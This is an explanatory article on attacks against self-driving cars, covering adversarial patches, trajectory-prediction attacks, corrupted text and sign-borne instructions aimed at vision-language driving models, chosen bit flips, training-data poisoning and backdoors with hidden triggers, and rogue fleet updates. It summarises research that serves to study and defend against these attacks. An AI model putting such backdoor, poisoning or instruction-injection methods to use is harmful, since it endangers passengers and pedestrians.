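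At a four-way stop, Apollo lets vehicles and bicycles that arrived earlier go first. It checked for waiting bicycles well beyond the edge of the lane, so it also counted bicycles parked off the road. In simulation, the car waited at an empty junction for parked bicycles to leave. In another case, Apollo gave up a lane change because a car was following closely behind, although the target lane was empty. Apollo then missed its turn.

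Most of this evidence is from simulation, but Wan and colleagues recreated one case with a real car. They put a box and a rubbish bin beside a marked lane in a car park and recorded LiDAR data while a person drove past. In every frame, Autoware detected both objects correctly and its planner returned a stop decision.

Only one of the nine weaknesses looked like a programming error, which a patch could fix. The other eight came from deliberate caution. A smaller margin would avoid some needless stops but would also bring the car closer to a child standing between two boxes. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink at low speed, when a car needs less room, but they did not work out a safe formula. These planners follow rules written by programmers rather than learned behaviour, so retraining a model would not help.

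The same stop can happen by chance, for example when residents put out their rubbish bins. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes beside traffic cones that were not blocking the road. Remote staff intervened twice and made the situation worse. The car's display showed the cones correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspected the planner, but Waymo had not published a cause.

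The stop is a functional insufficiency if a resident happens to leave the boxes there, and deliberate interference if someone arranges them to stop the car, although the boxes, the sensor data and the code are identical. The two cases differ in how often and where the stop happens. Suppose one roadside spot in 100,000 has the wrong arrangement by accident, and a fleet passes a million spots a day. The fleet would make about ten needless stops a day, scattered across the city. An attacker can cause a single stop outside a fire station and choose when it happens.

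An attacker with access to the vehicle's own network could also feed the planner false data, but placing a box requires no such access.

### An odd but possible path

Planners also rely on forecasts of what other vehicles will do, and these forecasts usually come from a neural network. The network receives an object's recent positions and outputs its likely future ones. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by average displacement error, which is the average distance between the predicted positions and the ones the object really reached:

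ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖predicted positionₜ − actual positionₜ‖

where T is the number of future moments.

Small changes to a vehicle's past positions can greatly alter its predicted path because the forecast is much longer than the history. One common dataset provides four positions over two seconds, from which the model has to predict the next six seconds. If the last two positions, half a second apart, differ by 0.3 metres to the side, the vehicle seems to be drifting at 0.6 metres per second. Over six seconds, that drift would move it 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane. A trained model also uses the other positions and the surrounding traffic, so it won't extrapolate quite this simply.

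Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how far an attacker could exploit this by driving a car near the victim. They moved each point on recorded paths by up to one metre, which is enough for a car in the middle of an urban lane to reach the line but not cross it. They also kept the car's speed, acceleration and changes in acceleration within the normal range of the recorded traffic, so that a real car could follow the altered path.

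The tests covered ten combinations of models and datasets. The altered paths raised the prediction error by around 150% on average, and 62.2% of the attacks moved the forecast by more than half a lane width. In one scenario, a car driving straight ahead appeared to be changing lanes, and the victim car braked to let it in. On a motorway, that could cause a rear-end collision.

*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a more detailed model of how vehicles move to keep the paths realistic. Its attack raised the prediction error by more than 50%, and in simulation it led a car to drive off the road or hit other vehicles. The smaller increase may be partly due to the stricter standard for a realistic path, but the models and data also differ, so it isn't possible to say how much.

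Such an attack looks difficult to carry out. The attacker needs access to the victim's prediction model, or at least a way to query it, and has to forecast the surrounding traffic before calculating the path. The attacking car must then follow that path precisely. A person would struggle to stay within a few centimetres of it, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could steer the car.

Drivers take odd paths by accident when they swerve around potholes or look at a phone. The wrong forecast behind the Zoox crash in Las Vegas also came from another car's movement, which nobody had designed to mislead a model.

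Acceleration changed unusually often along all the calculated paths. Zhang and colleagues therefore added irregular paths to the training data and smoothed the positions before the model received them. These measures reduced the error under attack by 28%. If an attack raises an error from 1 metre to 2.5 metres, a 28% reduction brings it down to 1.8 metres, still 80% above normal.

They decided against adversarial training, partly because it takes a lot of computation and partly because it protects poorly against attacks whose aims differ from those used in training. Cao, Xu and colleagues did use it in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), together with extra training data suited to driving. Their model performed 46% better under attack and only 3% worse on normal data. It also reduced severe accidents when they connected it to a planner. The 3% loss applies on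 every trip, while the benefit appears only if somebody attacks or an ordinary driver happens to move in a similar way.

### When one model does the driving

The attacks so far target one stage of the pipeline, but an end-to-end model merges the stages. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether fooling such a model is enough to control the car. They used TCP, NEAT and Rails, three driving programs, called agents, from a public competition held in the CARLA driving simulator. All three take camera images as input. NEAT's model outputs a series of points for the car to drive through, Rails's model outputs control commands, and TCP's model can output both.

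Wong and colleagues calculated patterns for a patch on the road. They had full knowledge of the models but could not alter the rest of the software. One kind of patch, meant to stop the car, worked against all three agents. A patch of random noise had no effect on TCP, so an unusual object on the road was not enough to mislead that agent.

The other kind was meant to steer the car out of its lane or make it miss a turn. It made the models in TCP and NEAT output the wrong direction, but it failed against the full agents because both run ordinary code after the model. If the model's points lead too far from the next point on the planned route, the agent ignores them and uses satellite positioning to steer towards the route. A controller then converts the chosen direction into steering commands, and this step can also weaken a sudden change.

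To find out which part had protected the cars, Wong and colleagues switched off the route rules. The attack then succeeded against TCP but still failed against NEAT, probably because of NEAT's controller. With the rules on, the car stayed in its lane even when they replaced the model's output with a constant left turn. They estimate that the rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

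No comparable rule prevented the needless stop, perhaps partly because such a rule is harder to write. Software can safely ignore a command to steer away from the route, but if it ignores a command to brake, the car may fail to stop for a pedestrian. These agents are therefore vulnerable to the same kind of failure as the cautious planners in Apollo and Autoware.

The protective route rules are also vulnerable because they depend on satellite positioning. Wong and colleagues assumed in their simulator that the attacker could not tamper with the positioning signal. A false signal of the kind that Shen and colleagues studied might cause the rules to misdirect the car. The rules can also cause errors when there is no attacker.

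The test covered two places in one simulated town, with agents published in 2021 and 2022. The researchers switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, so its colours did not change in sun or shade as a printed patch's would. The stopping result therefore probably overstates how well such a patch would work on a street. The steering result is more informative, because the attack failed even though the conditions favoured it.

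### Models that read and write

Some newer systems use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and text and outputs a path for the car. Some of these models first write a short explanation, such as "slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle". *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 and its successor Alpamayo 1.5.

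They corrupted only the text instructions, not the images, by changing capital letters, scrambling words or altering single characters while keeping the meaning the same. Such errors can arise by accident when speech recognition mishears a passenger or a program processes text badly.

They ran two kinds of test. The first used 195 recorded scenes, so the model's output had no effect on the next image. They tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. In the second, the model drove the car in 50 simulated scenes and received one randomly corrupted text each time it ran, with no search for the best one. The table gives the share of successful attacks.

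| Model | Path changed, recorded scenes | Reasoning changed, recorded scenes | Path changed, simulated driving | Reasoning changed, simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 34% | up to 89% | 72% | up to 62% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 12% | up to 63% | 48% | up to 44% |

The path figures are higher in simulated driving even though the attack there was cruder. An early error changes what the car sees next, so small deviations can add up. The two tests also define success differently.

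In the recorded scenes, an attack succeeded if the corrupted text added more than a metre to the average error of the predicted path, which doesn't necessarily mean a crash. In simulated driving, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 led to about three or four additional collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, so the attack's effect on that measure is hard to judge.

Clear malicious instructions affected Alpamayo 1's planned path much less than garbled harmless ones. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues gave the model well-written text intended to mislead it, the average error of its path was between 0.84 and 0.88 metres, no worse than the 0.93 metres with neutral text. The model seems to have largely ignored such instructions. Filtering text for malicious content would therefore miss the more effective attack, which uses garbled text with no malicious content.

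Corruption also changed the path more often when the text was longer, in 53% of recorded scenes with 51 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 15% with 12 tokens. A simple program that restored spelling, capital letters and spacing before the text reached the model cut the attack's overall success rate against the reasoning from 84% to 43%. The program would also help against accidental typing errors. Teymoorianfard and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

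In these tests, the written explanation and the path were only weakly related. Sometimes the reasoning changed a lot while the car drove much as before, and sometimes the path changed while the reasoning stayed almost the same. Investigators therefore can't rely on written reasoning to replace the intermediate output that end-to-end models lack. Even if they read that the car "slowed for the lead vehicle", they can't assume that this is why it slowed.

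The explanation also takes time to write. In some cases the corrupted text made the explanation at least twice as long, and the computing time rose in proportion. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second its response is delayed.

An attacker would need access to the car's text input to corrupt the text directly. But a model that can read might also follow instructions that its camera picks up. In *CHAI*, Luis Burbano and colleagues (2025) tested this with written commands on signs. They used an automated search to choose the wording and tried the signs on language-based models for drones and cars, and on a real robotic vehicle. The signs changed the models' decisions more reliably than earlier attack methods did.

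This doesn't contradict the finding that Alpamayo ignored malicious text, because the models were different and the commands arrived through the camera. Anyone can hold up a cardboard sign, while using a text input requires far more access. An advertisement that happens to contain an instruction could have the same effect by accident. A car can't simply ignore written words, because temporary signs at road works often contain nothing else.

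## Can an attacker change the model, the software or the whole fleet?

Unlike attacks on signs, sensors and satellite signals, an attack on the car's network, its training data or the company's servers can change the car's software, perhaps in many cars at once. Dede and colleagues describe three such hypothetical scenarios. The table gives their ratings for these and, for comparison, for their altered road sign scenario.

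| Scenario | Entry point | Reach | Impact | Ease of detection | Risk of spreading | Recovery effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign | The roadside | Cars passing one spot | Medium to high | Easy to hard | Low | Medium |
| False values inside the car | The dashboard computer or a garage visit | One car, or every car with the same flaw | High | Difficult | High | High |
| "SHOP" sign | Reports that cars send to the manufacturer | The fleet after an update, but only at altered signs | High | Easy to difficult | Medium | High |
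| Rogue update | The manufacturer's servers | The fleet at once | High to crucial | Medium | High | Medium to high |

### False values inside the car

The computer behind the dashboard screen often has its own internet connection. In one scenario, an attacker exploits a flaw in it remotely, moves on to the car's internal network, and changes the values that the perception software sends to the planning software. Someone with access to the car during maintenance could do the same by fitting a tampered part.

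From there, the attacker bypasses most of the protection against roadside attacks. The tracker smooths away most of the false movement that a roadside attacker creates, but an attacker inside the network can write in a wrong speed after the tracker has finished. Comparing camera and LiDAR data doesn't help if the attacker makes the change after the comparison. A passenger is unlikely to notice a wrong value, because perception feeds planning with little human oversight (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*).

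Dede and colleagues assume that the attacker makes only small changes, to avoid detection, and calculates them against a learned planning model. Commercial cars did not yet have such models. But a conventional planner also makes bad decisions if it receives a false speed, and one of their examples, replacing a braking command with an acceleration command, requires no knowledge of AI.

In 2015, researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the mobile network to take over a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep had no self-driving planner to mislead, so they sent commands to its controls. False values can also arise inside a car by accident, as they did in the Teslas recalled in 2021.

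### Choosing which bits to flip

An attacker with access to the car's computer could also alter the model by flipping bits in the memory that stores its weights. Random flips rarely endanger a car, but an attacker can look for the few that do.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system, in a driving simulator. In scenarios where the car approached a slower or stopping vehicle, or another car cut in, they flipped two bits in the model's weights. They compared random bits with deliberately chosen ones, and random moments with moments when a wrong command would be most dangerous, such as when the car ahead was already close.

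| Bits | Moment | Drives ending in a forward collision | Drives ending in a side collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Dangerous | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen | Random | 21.5% | 59% |
| Chosen | Dangerous | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. Timing may have mattered less partly because the random moments all came from a 20-second period when the car was already moving fast and closing in on the vehicle ahead. The model has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits. Even if a million of those pairs were dangerous, a random double flip would hit one only about once in 53,000 attempts.

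Flipping bits in weights chosen at random from the 50 that most affect the model's accuracy caused no collisions either. The successful attack flipped bits chosen to push the planned path in a particular direction, such as left. Zhao and colleagues flipped two bits because common error-correcting memory repairs a single flipped bit but not two in the same block. Such memory usually detects and reports a double error, so a car that responded to the warning could reload its model. The researchers did not test a real vehicle.

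Other kinds of network are also vulnerable to a few chosen bit flips. *BitFlipScope* (2025) summarises experiments in which 2 to 24 flips were enough to compromise 11 network designs. In another experiment, three flips reduced a language model's accuracy from 67.3% to zero. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that the number of flips needed to attack robot-control models depended on how the models produced movements.

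Storing weights as 8-bit numbers limits the damage from a random bit flip but protects less well against a deliberate one. Such networks usually keep a few values in a more precise format, according to Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. In six image networks, the 8-bit values made up 90.3% to 99.8% of the bits, so a random flip would usually land among them. A flip in one of the typical high-precision groups changed the output 65 to 12,000 times as much as a flip in the 8-bit values, measured by the squared difference.

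Under ideal conditions, aiming at those groups reduced ten networks to the accuracy of guessing in at least 81.5% of runs, with a median of at most 24 flips. The attacker did not need to know the weights. The attack also worked on a real computer, where it reduced four language models to guessing in the median run. But the attacker's program had to run on the same machine as the model, and none of the models drove a car. On a vehicle, an attacker would first need a way in, such as a flaw in the dashboard computer.

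The attacker's aim also affects how noticeable the damage is. According to *VAP* (2024), a program that crashes after a flip can be fixed by restarting it, while a silent error can do more harm. A car whose model produces random outputs would probably misbehave at once. The flips that Zhao and colleagues chose shifted the car's path in one direction, which would be harder to recognise as a fault.

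### The sign that says "SHOP"

Cars on the road send their manufacturer recordings of situations their software had trouble interpreting, which the company can use to improve the next version of the model. In the third scenario, an attacker puts up a sign that is shaped like a stop sign but says "SHOP". Human drivers ignore it, but cars stop for it and report an anomaly. An employee reviews the reports and trains the model not to stop for this sign. The attacker repeats this with different cars until an update includes the change, then alters the T on a real stop sign to an H so that updated cars won't stop for it.

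The attacker hasn't broken into any computer, and the employee has labelled every picture correctly. Dede and colleagues consider the attack easy to detect if the company checks its anomaly reports carefully, since several octagonal shop signs in a short time would look odd. Detection can be difficult once the model has learned from the pictures. They rate the risk of spreading as only medium, although the update would reach the whole fleet, perhaps because the attacker still has to alter a sign at each junction. A shopkeeper with an octagonal sign could start the same process by accident.

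### How little data a backdoor needs

The SHOP sign is a case of poisoning, and it leaves a backdoor in the model, a hidden rule that has no effect until a particular trigger appears. Here the trigger is the letter H. Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data minimises

total loss = (1 − ρ) × loss on clean data + ρ × loss on poisoned data

where ρ is the poisoned share. If an attacker mislabelled 2.5% of ordinary stop signs, the correct labels on the other 97.5% would mostly outweigh them. A trigger avoids this competition because it doesn't appear in the clean data. The model can learn the hidden rule and still do well on everything else.

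In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) tested this on a driving system in which one model predicts the next few video frames and another uses that prediction to plan a path. They edited a delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames of some training clips and left the next four unchanged, so the video model learned to predict that this rider disappears. They did not change the planning model or its training data.

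When 2.5% of the clips were poisoned (about 700 of 28,130), the rider disappeared from the prediction and the system planned to drive on in 70.0% of tests. When 5% were poisoned, this happened in 86.2% of tests. In the cases where the poisoned model removed the rider, the planner drove on about 93% of the time. The poisoned models handled ordinary scenes at least as well as the clean one, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

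The clean model made the same dangerous error in 12.5% of tests, which is a functional insufficiency. The 5% backdoor was less precise than its designers intended. It caused the error in 24.6% of tests with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle, so testers might discover it through unusually frequent errors with other cyclists. The evaluation used recorded front-camera scenes and one open-source system. It did not measure collisions, and the rider existed only in edited images.

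A backdoor can also require two conditions at once. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an image-and-text driving model to give a harmful answer when the picture showed graffiti on a wall and the question was in another language, such as Chinese instead of English. Across tests with 2.5%, 5% and 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded about 87% of the time on a smaller version of the model and 90% on a larger one. It almost never activated without the full trigger. If the trigger graffiti appeared in one test scene in a thousand and, independently, one question in a thousand was in the other language, a random test would combine them once in a million. This test also used stored data, without a car.

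The share of training data an attacker must poison varies with the model and the trigger. For general-purpose models that combine images and text, *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that image triggers that worked poorly with 1% poisoned data became reliable at about 5%. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used the movements of other vehicles as the trigger and poisoned 10% to 40% of the data. Poisoning more of the data strengthened the hidden behaviour but worsened normal driving, which makes the attack easier to notice.

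Poisoning 2.5% of the clips means altering 700 in a small research dataset but 2.5 million in a collection of 100 million. Poisoning a fleet's data would therefore be much harder if the attack depends on the share of poisoned clips, but not if about 700 clips are still enough. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, though. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) considers an attacker who can alter only part of the training data for software that labels each area of an image. The trigger could be a printed sticker. Manufacturers may also inherit a backdoor, because developers often start from models they find online, and Dede and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees where these come from.

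### An update from the manufacturer's servers

In the fourth scenario, an attacker sends the fleet malicious software through the manufacturer's update system. The attacker might exploit a badly configured server, impersonate an administrator or work for the company. The cars accept the update because it comes from a server they trust. In Dede and colleagues' example, the new software stops the cars from recognising pedestrians.

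Detection is rated medium because a company can afford good monitoring, but each additional server gives attackers another target. Restoring the old version may be difficult if the attacker has also changed the certificates that cars use to check updates. Digital signatures make the attack harder, but an insider with permission to sign could still carry it out.

If an update stopped a whole fleet from detecting pedestrians, someone would probably notice within hours, but a subtler fault could last much longer. Waymo took eleven weeks to begin correcting its faulty school-bus update, although nobody was trying to hide the error. A backdoor that activates only in certain places could take even longer to find.

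### Remote staff and servers

A robotaxi service also depends on people and computers outside the car. If the cars need remote staff or cloud servers to keep driving, these are in effect part of the driving system, and losing them can stop many cars at once. A lost server connection may explain the stoppage in Wuhan, though nobody has confirmed the cause.

The San Francisco power cut that left many Waymo cars waiting for remote staff began with a fire at a substation. According to Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Waymo had over 800 cars in the Bay Area. It suspended service until the next day. An attacker who blocked the cars' connection to the remote staff, or overloaded the staff, could leave the cars waiting the same way without tampering with any AI component.

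Cutting a car's communications leaves its cameras and LiDAR working, so Dede and colleagues seem to overstate the effect when they write that it makes the car "essentially blind to the outside world". The effect depends on what the car does when it loses contact. If it always stops, a network failure can block the road. If it continues, it can clear the junction, but the company can't warn it about a closed street or call it back.

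An attacker who took over a remote employee's account could do more harm than one who cut the connection, for example by falsely telling a car that a junction was clear. The danger depends on how much authority remote instructions have over the car. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that operators differ in how much they use remote staff to monitor and control their vehicles. It quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants federal rules and a backup for remote operations. A second control centre would help after a fire or a cable failure, but it would not stop an attacker with a stolen password that works at both centres.

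### Break-ins at carmakers

The experiments with poisoned driving models and chosen bit flips used stored data, simulators or ordinary computers, but outsiders have got into carmakers' real servers.

In September 2024, the security researcher Sam Curry and colleagues published a flaw in Kia's dealer systems. The flaw let them locate a car, unlock it and start its engine using only its number plate. Kia had already fixed it and found no malicious use. In January 2025, Curry and Shubham Shah described similar access to Subaru cars in the United States, Canada and Japan through an employee website, which also showed a year of each car's past locations. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported in December 2024 that data from about 800,000 Volkswagen group electric cars had been accessible online, but this gave no control over the vehicles.

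None of these three cases gave anyone control of steering or brakes, but a security audit that Kaspersky presented in October 2025 came closer. Its researchers started from a contractor's public web application and reached the communication units in one manufacturer's cars. Kaspersky said an attacker could use this access to force a gear change or switch off the engine while the car was moving. It didn't name the manufacturer, so outsiders can't check the claim. The audit did not involve self-driving software or a false update to an AI model, but the route from a server through the car's communication unit to its controls would be just as useful for attacking a self-driving car's software or AI model.

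## Why can an attack not be treated as a rare malfunction?

Engineers usually describe malfunctions with a rate, such as one missed sign in so many encounters. It is tempting to treat attacks the same way, as one more rare event to add to the total. But a malfunction rate is an average over all the situations a car meets:

malfunction rate = sum over situations of (share of encounters × chance of failure in that situation)

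A car's average failure rate depends on how often it meets each situation, which is determined by traffic, weather and road conditions. A situation in which the car always fails adds almost nothing to the rate if it almost never occurs. An attacker who can create that situation can make it occur every time at one place, so the average no longer describes what happens there. Machine-learning researchers make the same distinction. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average performance on randomly degraded images, and adversarial robustness as its worst-case performance on small changes tailored to that classifier.

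### One pattern, two frequencies

Suppose that a certain pattern of dirt and shadow on a stop sign always makes a robotaxi fail to stop, and that it arises by chance once in 100 million encounters with stop signs. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each pass 500 stop signs a day would have two million encounters a day. It would fail to stop for this reason about once every 50 days, usually in a different place each time.

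Now suppose that someone paints the same pattern on a stop sign at a junction that robotaxis pass 1,000 times a day. The fleet misses that sign all 1,000 times. The same software would take 50,000 days, or about 137 years, to make that many of these errors by chance.

The attacker also chooses the junction. Most missed stop signs cause no crash because nobody is crossing. Suppose a vehicle is crossing in one case out of 100 on average, but in one out of ten at a busy junction with poor visibility. The pattern would then lead to a dangerous encounter once in 5,000 days if it appeared by chance, but 100 times a day under attack.

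These numbers overstate the attack's effect, since real patterns rarely work every time and the company would probably notice repeated errors at one junction. But even if the pattern worked on only 10% of passes and the company diverted its cars after an hour, the fleet would make about four errors. Random malfunctions would take 200 days to cause as many.

Multiplying these figures by the probability of an attack, which may be tiny, is correct in principle, but past driving gives a poor estimate of that probability. Next winter's snow will probably resemble last winter's, whereas the number of attacks can jump after one video shows that a trick works. The probability also depends on how vulnerable the car is, because people are more likely to repeat an attack that succeeds. In a TARA, engineers therefore rate how feasible an attack is, while in a HARA they consider how often a car is exposed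 to a hazardous situation.

### What failure-free miles can show

The most direct way to show that a failure is rare is to drive a long way without one. If the failure rate per mile is R, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is about e^(−Rn). Suppose a company has driven n miles without a death and wants to claim, with confidence C, that its fatality rate is below R. It needs enough miles that a fleet with rate R would have had only a 1 − C chance of such a clean record. Setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

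n = −ln(1 − C) / R

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to the American fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With C at 95%, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, and n comes to about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. (They used a more exact formula, which gives the same answer at such low rates.)

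After a single death, the company no longer has a clean record and has to estimate the fatality rate from the deaths that occur. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists similar estimates from industry, including Mobileye's estimate that showing a 99.9% improvement on human drivers would take 30 billion miles. It criticises these models for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

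In 2016 Google's test fleet had 55 vehicles, too few to make driving hundreds of millions of miles practical. A fleet about the size of Waymo's, with 4,000 cars each driving 150 miles a day, would cover 275 million miles in about 15 months. Companies may therefore soon routinely offer evidence based on such distances.

The formula assumes that the miles driven are representative of future miles. This assumption can fail even without an attacker, since a clean record in Phoenix is weak evidence that a car will drive safely in Naples. The Joint Research Centre points out that much of the development of automated driving takes place in the United States and China, so the training data may not reflect Europe's narrow roads and multilingual signs.

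For attacks, the problem is worse. The relevant number is how often the cars have met an attack, and 275 million ordinary miles may not contain a single one. Solved for confidence, the formula becomes:

C = 1 − e^(−Rn)

If n is zero, C is zero, whatever failure rate the company claims.

If a company's cars drive past altered signs 300 times in testing without an error, it can claim with 95% confidence that they misread fewer than 1% of such signs. But the claim covers only the patterns and conditions in the test. An attacker who sees one of those patterns fail to fool a car can try a different one.

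A clean record still has some value. It includes any attacks that took place, so it puts an upper bound on the harm from all causes combined over that period. But using it to predict the following year requires assuming that attackers will not become more numerous or skilful.

Averages can also hide important risks when nobody is attacking. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, argues that safety involves much more than net failure rates, citing negligent driving and the transfer of risk as examples.

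### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Simulators let researchers compare chance with choice directly. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, whose random faults never endangered the car, also wrote a program that searches for dangerous ones. At each moment of a simulated drive, it calculates a safety margin:

margin = distance the car can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop

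The program then predicts how each possible fault, such as a wrong throttle command or a missing obstacle, would spread through the driving software and change the margin. It selects the faults that would turn a positive margin into a negative one. In one example, a car was driving at 33.5 m/s on a freeway when another vehicle changed lanes and cut the margin from 20 metres to 2. A wrong throttle command at that moment caused a crash. If the same command had come a few seconds earlier, the car would probably have had room to recover.

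One scenario, with 41 types of fault and 2,400 moments, has 98,400 possible faults, and simulating them all would have taken 615 days. The program searched three scenarios in under four hours and selected 561 faults, of which 460 caused a hazard in simulation. All 460 came from 68 of the 7,200 moments in the three scenarios, less than 1%, such as when a pedestrian had just come into view. In a scenario with no other traffic in the car's lane, the program found no dangerous faults.

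*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison for deliberate interference. Malware in a simulated car running Baidu's Apollo altered the camera images so that the car misjudged where another road user was going. One version chose its target, moment and duration at random, while the other waited until the car had little room to react.

| Simulated test | Result counted | Chosen at random | Chosen by search or timing |
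|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental faults | Faults that caused a hazard | 0 of about 5,000 | 460 of 561 |
| Deliberate interference | Runs with forced emergency braking | 2.3% | 75.2% |
| Deliberate interference | Runs with an accident | 0% | 52.6% |

The first row probably exaggerates the difference. The three scenarios had 295,200 possible faults in total. If 460 of these were dangerous, 5,000 random picks from the same list should have included about eight. The random tests apparently found none because many of them used other kinds of fault, including bit flips in a graphics processor, which rarely affected the car's controls. Even if they had all drawn from the same list, random tests would have needed about 640 simulations to find one dangerous fault, while 82% of the program's selections were dangerous.

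The interference test assumed an attacker who had the driving software's source code and access to the live camera images. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to the danger on a real road, but the comparison between random and timed interference is informative because both versions had the same access. Zhao and colleagues later found a similar difference when they flipped bits in openpilot, with many collisions from chosen bits and none from random ones.

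Guided search also helps defenders, because a company that tests only at random will tend to miss the dangerous cases, whether a hardware fault or an attacker would later cause them.

### When two sensors fail together

Engineers add a second sensor so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. Suppose that a camera misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 cases, and so does a LiDAR. If the failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same pedestrian is:

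1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

The general rule is:

P(both fail) = P(camera fails) × P(LiDAR fails, given that the camera has failed)

The camera and LiDAR fail independently if the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. Even in ordinary driving, their failures aren't fully independent, because thick fog affects both. If each sensor fails once in 10,000 cases, independence would mean that both fail once in 100 million. But if the LiDAR fails in 1% of the cases in which the camera fails, both fail once in a million cases, which is 100 times as often. Engineers can measure this effect in driving data and correct for it.

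If an attacker targets both sensors, their failures are no longer independent. If the attack works on each sensor 80% of the time, both fail in 64% of attempts, which is 64 million times the calculated rate. The attacker may not need a separate tool for each sensor. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) cites physical attacks designed to cause collisions in cars that combine several sensors. An attacker can also target the combining step. *RESBev* (2026) describes an attack on how models match features between cameras when merging their images into one overhead view.

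Cars also have redundancy over time, because a tracker can fill in when a detector misses an object for a few frames. Even accidental misses come in runs of consecutive frames. Jha reports in *Design and Assessment of Safe Autonomous Vehicles* that the longest 1% of detection gaps lasted at least 31 frames for pedestrians and 59 for vehicles.

The usual tracking filter also relies on position errors being equally likely in every direction, so that they mostly cancel. Ten random errors of 0.2 metres to the left or right typically add up to about 0.6 metres, but ten errors of the same size to the left add up to 2 metres, even though each one looks like ordinary noise on its own.

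Redundancy still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to understand and reach both sensors, and a conflict between their readings may reveal the attack. But this protection depends on the attacker's skill and equipment, so engineers can't calculate it by multiplying the sensors' failure rates.

### Fixes and fleets

Repairing malfunctions gradually lowers their rate. Suppose that the one-in-100-million rate in the invented example comes from 20 different patterns, each of which appears once in two billion encounters. If engineers fix 19 of them, the malfunction rate falls by 95%, because dirt and shadow form the last pattern no more often than before. But an attacker who finds that pattern can still use it at every pass, so the 19 fixes lengthen the attacker's search without reducing the damage.

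Fixes for malfunctions can fail too, as when Waymo's vehicles entered closed freeway lanes again after an update. But nobody had moved the cones in response to the update, as an attacker might.

Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record for this reason. Researchers published hundreds of papers on such defences between 2014 and 2019, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, knew of only one whose results a third party had confirmed. Some of the others had only made errors harder to find with the usual search methods, and attackers then switched to other methods.

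A pattern that works on one car will usually also work on others with the same software, so an attack can stop many cars at once. An average failure rate doesn't show this risk. If 1,000 cars stall independently, each about once in 1,000 hours, the fleet averages one stall an hour, which one or two tow trucks can handle. If a shared weakness makes them all stall together once in 1,000 hours, the average is the same, but 1,000 lanes are blocked at once.

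An accidental failure can also stop many cars at once, as a lost server connection may have done in Wuhan. But an attacker can choose to trigger the shared weakness during rush hour or an evacuation.

### Do the two weaknesses share one root?

Ford and colleagues object to treating attacks and ordinary errors as separate problems. They argue that if a classifier makes mistakes on randomly degraded images, it must also make mistakes on some images very close to the clean original, and an attacker can find those images.

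Their argument is geometric. An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each brightness value. In the simplest case, a flat boundary separates the images that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. Random noise moves the image in every dimension at once, but only the movement towards the boundary can cause an error. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each dimension and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy images wrong, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is:

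d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution. A colour image 32 pixels square has 3,072 values, and noise with σ = 0.1 moves it a total distance of about 5.54. If the classifier gets 1% of these noisy images wrong, the nearest error is 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and σ is 0.1. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary needs a change less than a twentieth the size of the noise.

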